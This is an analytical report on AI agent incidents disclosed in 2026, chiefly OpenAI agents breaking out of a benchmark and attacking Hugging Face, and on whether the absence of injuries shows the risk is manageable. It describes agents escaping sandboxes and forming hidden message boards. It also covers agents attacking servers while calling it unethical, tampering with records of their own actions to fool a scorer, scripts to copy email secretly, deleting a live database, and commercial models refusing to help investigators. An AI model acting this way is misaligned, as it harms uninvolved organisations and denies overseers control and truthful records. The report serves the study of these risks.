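# AI incidents without injuries as evidence about the safety of advanced AI

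## The incidents of 2026 and the harm they did

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or crosses a limit people have set for it. In 2026, several companies that build the most capable AI models disclosed a series of these incidents. Their systems had broken into other organisations' computers and reached the internet by routes their operators meant to block. In one set of tests, they acted against real people outside the test. Nobody has reported a bodily injury or a death from these events.

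Some people take this record as a sign that the risk from advanced AI is manageable, since the systems misbehaved and the damage stayed small. Others see a series of near misses and would not count on the next one ending the same way. They disagree about whether the absence of injuries shows that the risk is low. Testing that inference requires first setting out what the systems did, who was harmed, and how much harm they did other than injury.

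### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions that distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The harm in an incident may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that injures nobody can therefore still be an incident.

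Researchers who collect cases involving AI agents tend to use the word "incident" more broadly. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) counts an event as an incident if an agent produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved, whether or not damage followed. The OECD would classify the harmless ones as hazards. The broader definition is more practical for the events of 2026 because public accounts usually establish that an agent crossed a limit but often don't describe the damage.

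An injury-free incident is an AI incident with no known bodily injury or death, whatever other harm it did. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, either because a barrier held or by chance. An injury-free incident is not always a near miss, though people often treat the two terms as one. If an agent steals a database and publishes it, the incident is injury-free, but it is not a near miss because the harm occurred.

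Two more terms recur in the accounts. A sandbox is a test environment that its operators mean to cut off from real systems. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 incidents began at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and spread to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report published the same day. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six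 days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, and there was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness and asks it to use that weakness to obtain a secret string, the "flag". To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safety filters used in its public products. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, which was the only way the instructions allowed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be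 broken in the intended way. Tens of thousands of agents started work on the tasks. About 95 per cent of those that ended up in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, and left a note asking for it in the internal store from which agents download software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed part of this at about that time. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the store. A security alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it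 did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the store out. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which also cleared the notes. When OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, the people in charge of the response had not yet understood that agents had been using the store to exchange messages.

The agents built another one on 8 July. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided the labour, and a single agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the result might help the rest.

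About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. As the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board took part soon after finding it, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was outside their task and unethical. A minority declined to take part. OpenAI publishes the reasoning of agents that read the board, judged the attack wrong and left, and describes others that took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

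Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test solutions, according to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a trick for producing any flag, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence because they could search the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from logged actions. According to OpenAI, its own version of the scorer never checked how a flag was obtained, so the intrusion could not have improved any score.

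There is less dispute about what the agents accessed. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days from 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmark.

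Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating that last figure, which has been widely repeated, as the extent of the intrusion, because it covers only customer content. The agents also opened a store of 136 keys and had permission to write to some of Hugging Face's systems. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the proposal was closed without reaching any product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public or the software it ships.

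Hugging Face detected the compromise first, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security signals. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, still without knowing whose agents they were. It also reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI first heard of the break-in from the public disclosure, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, agent activity inside OpenAI's own network set off an alarm there. The next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the intruders, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and learned that OpenAI's own systems were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

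By 19 July the agents had also gone further into OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator rights over a research cluster and creating entry points that may have exposed part of it to the internet. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload on that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on which part of the definition one emphasizes. OpenAI failed for weeks to keep the agents within their limits, but stopped them within days of seriously trying. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, without saying that one took place.

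The financial cost is only partly known. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time and gone through more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts consulted for Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimated the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, but cautioned that OpenAI may have used existing research capacity and spent nothing extra. The company then paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new safeguards add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of some training, though OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

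Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. It also asked OpenAI for $100 million. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, the money would pay for cyber defence across the Hugging Face community, so it is not an estimate of the damage, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request.

### The other cases

The Hugging Face intrusion led other developers to search their logs, and more cases came out between July and September. The table lists the main ones as Bouke records them, along with one older case from ordinary use. "Not described" in the last column means that the audit records an effect outside the approved scope without describing any damage, though damage may still have occurred.

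| Case | Event and disclosure | Setting | Effect | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026; July 2026 | Evaluation with the security firm Irregular | Reached a real company that shared an identity with the test target | Breach; damage not described |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2026; July 2026 | Evaluation | Published a software package on a public registry | Package ran on 15 systems |
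| Anthropic research model | 2026; July 2026 | Evaluation whose target had expired | Compromised an unrelated computer, then stopped | Breach; damage not described |
| Gemini (Google) | May 2026; August 2026 | Evaluation with Irregular | Three intrusions into real systems; stopped each time on recognising them as real | Not described |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026; August 2026 | Evaluation with Irregular | Effect on a real system that the test should have excluded | Not described |
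| UK AI Security Institute tests | July 2026; August 2026 | Evaluation of cyber abilities | Several agents acted against real people and organisations | Not described |
| Australian statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | June 2026; September 2026 | Evaluation | Reached a government portal | Not described |
| Public wiki | May 2026; September 2026 | Training | Several agents used a dormant wiki as a message board | Unapproved edits |
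| User images | July 2026; September 2026 | Training | Images from users ended up on public hosting sites | Exposure of the images |
| Production database | July 2025; July 2025 | Ordinary use | An agent deleted a live database | Loss of data |

The figure of 15 systems comes from Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". The package was malicious, so the owner of each system ran hostile code that an AI model had written for a test.

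The phrase "three breached organisations" obscures differences between the three Anthropic cases. The research model stopped its attack when it realised that the computer it had broken into had nothing to do with its task, while Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 carried on. Stopping limited what came next, but the breach had already happened. The same is true of Gemini, which broke off all three of its intrusions.

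Bouke's full audit covers 22 incidents, 18 of them from 2026. It takes in events made public between January 2025 and late September 2026, and admits a case only if the developer, an evaluator or a public authority has reported it first-hand. The main counts are these:

- Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. One happened in ordinary use.
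- Twenty had an effect outside the approved scope. The two exceptions were experiments built so that the effect could not leave the sandbox.
- In thirteen the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked a human. The reports on five others leave the matter open.
- Six involved a task that the agent could not complete within its limits. For nine, the reports do not allow a judgement.
- Seven involved several agents, and each time the agents had improvised a shared channel that nobody had meant to give them.

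One of the four remaining cases on stopping does not fit the picture of agents that never give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because someone had set up the test wrongly, and tried to give up seven more times, but the effect outside its limits still occurred.

Two features of the audit limit what it can show about harm. Almost all of its cases come from developers' testing and training, so it provides very little evidence about the far larger number of agents used in businesses and homes. It also records only whether an effect went beyond the approved scope, which a developer can determine from its logs, and not how much damage the effect did. The people affected would have to report the damage, and some had no way of knowing about it. Even the developer took nearly eight weeks to notice the Australian case. There were no reported injuries in these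 22 cases, but for most of them nobody has checked whether there was other harm.

### Deaths involving other kinds of AI

No injuries are recorded for this class of agent incidents. Other AI incidents have involved injuries, and the clearest examples come from cars.

In March 2018 a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The Board said the probable cause was the human safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors and also assigned some responsibility to others.

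Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human remains responsible, have been involved in more fatal crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, two-thirds responsible. Tesla said it would appeal. In these cases the deaths and the use of the system are not in doubt, and the dispute is over how much to blame a product that encouraged people to trust it too much.

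Causation is harder to establish with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on causation. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. Nobody disputes that both teenagers talked to the chatbots at length before they died, but the claim that the chatbots caused their deaths is still an allegation.

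None of these systems broke out of a sandbox or attacked anyone's computers, so the deaths are weak evidence about what an agent will do when it meets a limit. They do disprove a broader claim, sometimes made alongside the narrower one, that AI has so far hurt nobody. The driving systems controlled heavy objects near people, and vulnerable people trusted the chatbots, whereas the agents in the 2026 cases mostly had access to servers.

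### Harm without injury

Data exposure is the best documented harm in the agent cases. At Hugging Face, agents not only read private datasets but also copied rows from them into public ones, where outsiders could have copied them. They also posted working credentials to the shared board, which made a secret found by one agent available to hundreds. In the user images case, the people exposed were presumably not developers, and they had no part in the training run that put their pictures on public sites.

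The agents also disrupted services, though on a modest scale. The 4 July outage affected a store that OpenAI's research depended on, and the company reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. The deletion of a live database in 2025 is a clearer example because it happened during ordinary use and the owner's business relied on the database.

Clean-up may well be the largest burden, and most of it never appears as damage. After an intrusion, the victim has to treat every key the intruder could have touched as stolen. Hugging Face went through more than 17,000 logged events, rebuilt the affected machines and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. The commercial AI models it first tried to use for the analysis refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to an openly available model running on its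 own computers. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. An account holder at another hosting service was in a similar position. The agents used its account to store stolen credentials, and OpenAI found no damage there beyond that use.

Deception is harder to assess, partly because much of it was aimed at a machine. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but flagged the idea as ethically doubtful, and another agent rejected it.

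Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests acted against real people, and in a separate internal test an agent used a leaked access key and made up data. People misled by an agent may lose money, time or reputation without appearing in a count of injuries, and may not learn that they were dealing with a machine.

An intrusion is also a harm in itself, even if the intruder takes little, and the company still has to secure its systems afterwards. Forlini notes that breaking into another company is a felony when a human does it, and that the law is unclear when an AI agent does.

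## The argument that harmless failures show a manageable risk

Agents broke into companies and exposed strangers' data in 2026, yet a good number of commentators still find the record more reassuring than alarming. They don't rely on the missing injuries alone. In its strongest form, pieced together from several texts, their argument runs:

1. The failures so far did little damage.
2. Their causes were ordinary, and engineers know how to fix them.
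3. Small failures come before large ones.
4. Institutions learn from the small ones.
5. So people can manage the risk as it appears, without drastic measures in advance.

No single author defends all five steps, and some who defend one of them attach a condition that turns out to matter.

### Who holds which premise

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the most careful version of the first claim in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. McGee (2026), in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, is much more worried, but he concedes that death by AI "isn't really a thing", leaving aside military uses and suicides that followed chatbot conversations.

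*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 editorial by Bloomberg's editors syndicated in The Korea Times, states the second premise most plainly. It attributes the incidents to lapses of oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom, gives more detail on the Hugging Face incident. According to the essay, training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and the agents had an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, in addition to the impossible tasks and the missing safety filters. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to learn where it fails. The premise requires only that people could have changed these conditions, even if poor configuration does not explain everything the agents did.

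The third premise comes from OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's reasoning. OpenAI now sees the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the moment, and they treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI says it did when it held back GPT-2, an early language model. Kapoor and Narayanan hold a view similar to OpenAI's current one, which they call the continuity hypothesis, and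 they count the 2026 incidents as support for it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. Its title borrows from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that complex systems produce some accidents however well people run them. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon such systems. The essay accepts his explanation of accidents but not this conclusion. It argues that society may decide that accepting an accident is better than rebuilding the technology, and that accidents also lead people to solutions they would not otherwise have looked for. It therefore holds that we should expect such incidents and "even welcome" them.

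Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the conclusion most bluntly when he told a Politico podcast that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. He said he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams. Narayanan and Kapoor had already reached a milder version in 2025. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

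Altman said he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, an exception that most of the angry replies overlooked. So he defends learning from failure only where the failures fall short of catastrophe. Both his position and the argument as a whole therefore require someone to know beforehand which failures those are.

### Harmless and useful are different claims

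The first premise looks weaker now than when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in mid-September. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report on the Altman interview, reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents built on its platform had broken into or harmed more than 100 organisations. The company was still going through about 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* mentions only that OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions, and a notification doesn't prove damage. New details also make an older case look worse. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted records at the real company it had reached by mistake. "Little damage" may still be a fair description, but the full extent of the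 damage isn't yet known.

The incidents may still have been useful, since a failure can teach a great deal whether or not it hurt anyone. Engineers get a real case in full detail, which they can try to reproduce and test countermeasures against. For this purpose, the messages that OpenAI's agents left behind are more useful than any imagined scenario. Officials and company boards also get a reason to act, which can come even from an event with little technical novelty. A harmless failure provides neither benefit if nobody notices it.

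Whether an incident is worth having does depend, however, on how much harm it does. The Foundation for American Innovation essay recommends treating accidents as a gift when people can reconstruct them, and it calls its own model case "cheap". The argument therefore still needs a weaker form of the first premise, that any harm is smaller than the value of the lesson. An incident's usefulness also doesn't settle who should bear the harm. A manufacturer that crashes a prototype loses its own aircraft, whereas Hugging Face and the people whose images ended up on public sites had no part in the tests. This is a real gap in the argument. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* quotes the technology company Proton making the point in an unkind jibe at Altman, that he accepts bad things "as long as they happen to you".

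### The Morris worm and CERT

The low-harm accident that the Foundation for American Innovation essay refers to is the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He wanted to measure the size of the network. A bug in his code made the program overwhelm the computers it reached, and within hours it had disabled some 6,000 of them, about a tenth of the internet at the time. By one contemporary estimate, it left 10,000 users unable to work.

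Nobody had the job of responding. Administrators and researchers at NASA Ames, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, most of them strangers, passed warnings through any channel that still worked and took the program apart overnight. They succeeded largely because a few of them had each other's phone numbers. Five days later, the National Computer Security Center held a meeting about the episode, where attendees, including the CIA and the Air Force, agreed that somebody needed to be in charge. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

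According to later testimony, CERT appeared within 72 hours, but the official announcement came after five weeks, and the first team consisted of four part-time workers, some with no security background. The harder problem was trust, according to a study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke that the essay draws on, because an informal circle of acquaintances could not grow as fast as a commercial internet. Working groups spent years on standards for response teams, and experts wrote a handbook for new ones. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, eleven years after the worm, much of the world still had no team to call. European and Asian-Pacific teams built their own accreditation schemes and drills. According to the essay, this work ended in 2005, seventeen years after the worm.

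This is good but narrow evidence for the fourth premise. A small failure did lead people to build institutions that they might otherwise not have built until a hostile attack. But those institutions mainly improved the response, and Melissa still spread. The worm is also a single case, picked because people learned from it, so it doesn't show how often small failures lead to a CERT and how often people patch the hole and move on.

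The timetable is the bigger problem, and the essay concedes that we don't have most of two decades this time. At OpenAI, only two months passed between an agent's first note in the package store and the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the response in 2026 has been quick. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. More than 40 companies and other organisations pledged to develop and share tools for defending software and agents. But CERT was also announced quickly, and the essay's main point about it is that the work after the announcement was harder.

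### What learning from a small failure requires

People can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it and tells those who could use the knowledge. Somebody must then repair the fault, and the repair has to keep working on later systems. People must also survive the next failure, which may happen before these steps are complete.

Companies have been poor at noticing such failures and responding to them. A former OpenAI safety worker, whose nonprofit grades AI companies on their safety practices, writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that OpenAI failed to respond adequately to three separate alarms. Anthropic and Meta didn't notice their own agents' intrusions until OpenAI's became public. This supports the argument in one respect, since one company's failure led others to search their logs, but until then nobody had learned anything from the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's agents.

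Earlier warnings from employees seem to have been no more effective than the alarms. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. If the report is right, OpenAI knew its monitoring was inadequate but did not want to slow down to address it.

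Disclosure has so far depended on goodwill. *Helen Toner* (Toner, 2026), a commentary by a former member of OpenAI's board, stresses that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because both companies chose to speak. OpenAI named itself on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, which is sooner than some critics allow. The Foundation for American Innovation essay has the truth emerging weeks later in a conference talk. The former safety worker writes that OpenAI kept quiet about another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and allegedly pressed employees to limit the investigation, which OpenAI disputes. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the company has since announced a system for disclosing such events and published six more of them. Bloomberg's editors want Congress to require confidential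 disclosure, which implies that disclosure isn't yet assured.

The repairs cast doubt on the argument's second premise. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, the change kept the agents from exchanging messages for about a day after the restart. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee says that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but that nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about this incident, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented it, but they also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If the fix was well known and OpenAI hadn't applied it, calling the cause ordinary is less comforting than it sounds, because the company needs to repair the way it makes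 decisions.

It is harder to judge whether a repair carries over to later systems. The Morris worm was a fixed program, so closing the holes it used stopped it for good. A developer replaces its models every few months, and the next model may find a way around a repair that the last one couldn't. Bloomberg's editors point to independent evaluations in which newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety benchmarks even as they become more capable. That is evidence of learning, at least for the faults the benchmarks cover.

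An incident that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 counts against this argument. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, but it is unsure. If it is right, a measure meant to make models more secure also introduced a new weakness.

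Past incidents don't guarantee that the next failure will be survivable. Booth reports that the consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that the next failure will also happen where it can do little harm. Iterative deployment doesn't provide one by itself, because it governs how developers release systems, and the worst incident of the year happened before release, in a test.

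### The same events as warnings

People who call these events warnings dispute different steps of the argument. Toner rejects the second premise. She says it is an open secret among developers that they had long expected something like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. Her view conflicts with Kapoor and Narayanan's less than it seems to, because they are discussing how to stop one particular break-out with known methods, while she is discussing how to reliably stop agents from cheating their way to a goal. All three agree that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

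Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputes that the small damage is reassuring. At a conference in November he said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, so far in cyberspace, and that they "could easily occur in financial markets". He gave no example from financial markets, so that part is a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, draws the opposite conclusion from the third premise. In Booth's article he asked what we should expect of much more powerful models if developers can't contain one of present ability. On this reading, a small failure does come first, but it is a sign of a larger one that the same people are no better prepared to contain.

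David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, disputes the conclusion. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*, he writes that "the time for trial and error is over". He argues that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that each failure does more damage as systems become more powerful, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants laboratories to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI rejects his description of its practices, and its spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".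 The company did both in 2026, so its practice is no longer pure trial and error, although the pauses came after the failures.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is a former safety engineer who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she objects to the word "rogue" for agents that pursued a task they had been given under a faulty reward. She therefore accepts that the causes were ordinary, but she also told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that what a nuclear plant considers safe is very different from what big technology companies do. Her position, which fits neither camp, shows that premise 2 alone doesn't establish premise 5, because ordinary causes still do damage if companies leave them in place.

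### The cost of overreaction

Defenders answer all of these critics by arguing that fear also does harm. The Foundation for American Innovation essay warns that banning whole categories of experiment, instead of building the capacity to respond when one escapes, would stifle progress without providing security. Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly in 2025 that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse, because the real harms will resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The Breakthrough Journal essay objects that talk of machines with their own aims distracts from what people may do with them.

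Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks panicked interpretations of the incident did damage by repeating the industry's story about how powerful its products are. He goes too far in denying that the agents were hacking or cheating, since many of them recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The best example of excessive caution comes from the incident itself, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. That harm actually occurred, whereas most of the other harms of caution raised in this debate are forecasts, and nobody in the debate puts a figure on them. The setbacks companies have accepted for caution so far, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause, look modest compared with the warnings, though longer halts would be more disruptive.

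The objection therefore has most force against bans and long halts, and very little against network isolation, monitoring or a duty to report, most of which the defenders themselves recommend. It also fits poorly with the fourth premise, because institutions learn from small failures partly when some people insist on treating them as serious. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the public has reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

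## How much a record without injuries can show

Drawing a conclusion about risk from the claim that the failures of 2026 did little damage requires estimating what will happen on the next thousand or million occasions when an agent could hurt somebody. Statisticians have a standard way to make this estimate from the past record when an event has never occurred, and the result depends almost entirely on how many such occasions there have been so far.

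### The rule of three

Suppose each run of a system has the same unknown chance, p, of injuring someone, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing n runs without an injury is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce that record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. By this result, known as the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without the event.

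Two reports from 2026 give counts precise enough to set an upper bound on the injury rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge in its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and the investigation found no evidence of resulting harm. With no injuries in 122 runs, the upper bound is 3/122, or about 2.5 per cent per run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. With no known injury in any of them, the bound is about 2 in 100,000 per run.

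Both figures are upper bounds, the highest injury rates that the records don't rule out, and the true rate may be zero. Over a million further runs, a rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 25,000 runs in which somebody gets hurt, and the bound from Anthropic's count would mean about 21. A system that injured someone once in 100,000 runs would have roughly one chance in four of completing 141,006 runs without an injury, and would then injure about ten people in the next million. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs three million runs without an injury.

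### What the two counts include

AISI's 122 runs cover seven models, with 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten runs that went out of bounds involved Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. For that model alone, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/43, or about 7 per cent.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these accounts and used them. If, hypothetically, the runs had come in groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, the 122 runs would amount to only about 12 independent trials, and the bound would rise above 20 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face is a more extreme case because some 700 agents took part in a single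 event.

Anthropic's count has different problems. It covers evaluation runs in which the company believed its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and the July review found three incidents across six of these runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and that these included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the company found nothing else of similar severity.

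A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity. All four incidents happened in test environments built by one outside partner, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny* cites the 141,006 figure next to the three cases and argues that the contractor's errors account for the whole alarm. If those errors explain the incidents, the denominator should be the number of runs with a working connection, not 141,006. An agent in a properly sealed environment could not reach anyone, so its good conduct there is weak evidence of what it would do with a connection. If 1,000 runs had one, again an invented figure, the bound would be 3 in 1,000.

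The review looked for internet access and intrusions into real systems, not for injuries. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions on their own, so anyone harmed indirectly would have had little reason to connect the harm with an AI test. If investigators would learn of only a fraction d of all injuries, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so missing half of them doubles it. Probably nobody was hurt in these runs, given what the agents had access to, but that judgement depends on knowing what the agents did, and the number of runs adds little to it.

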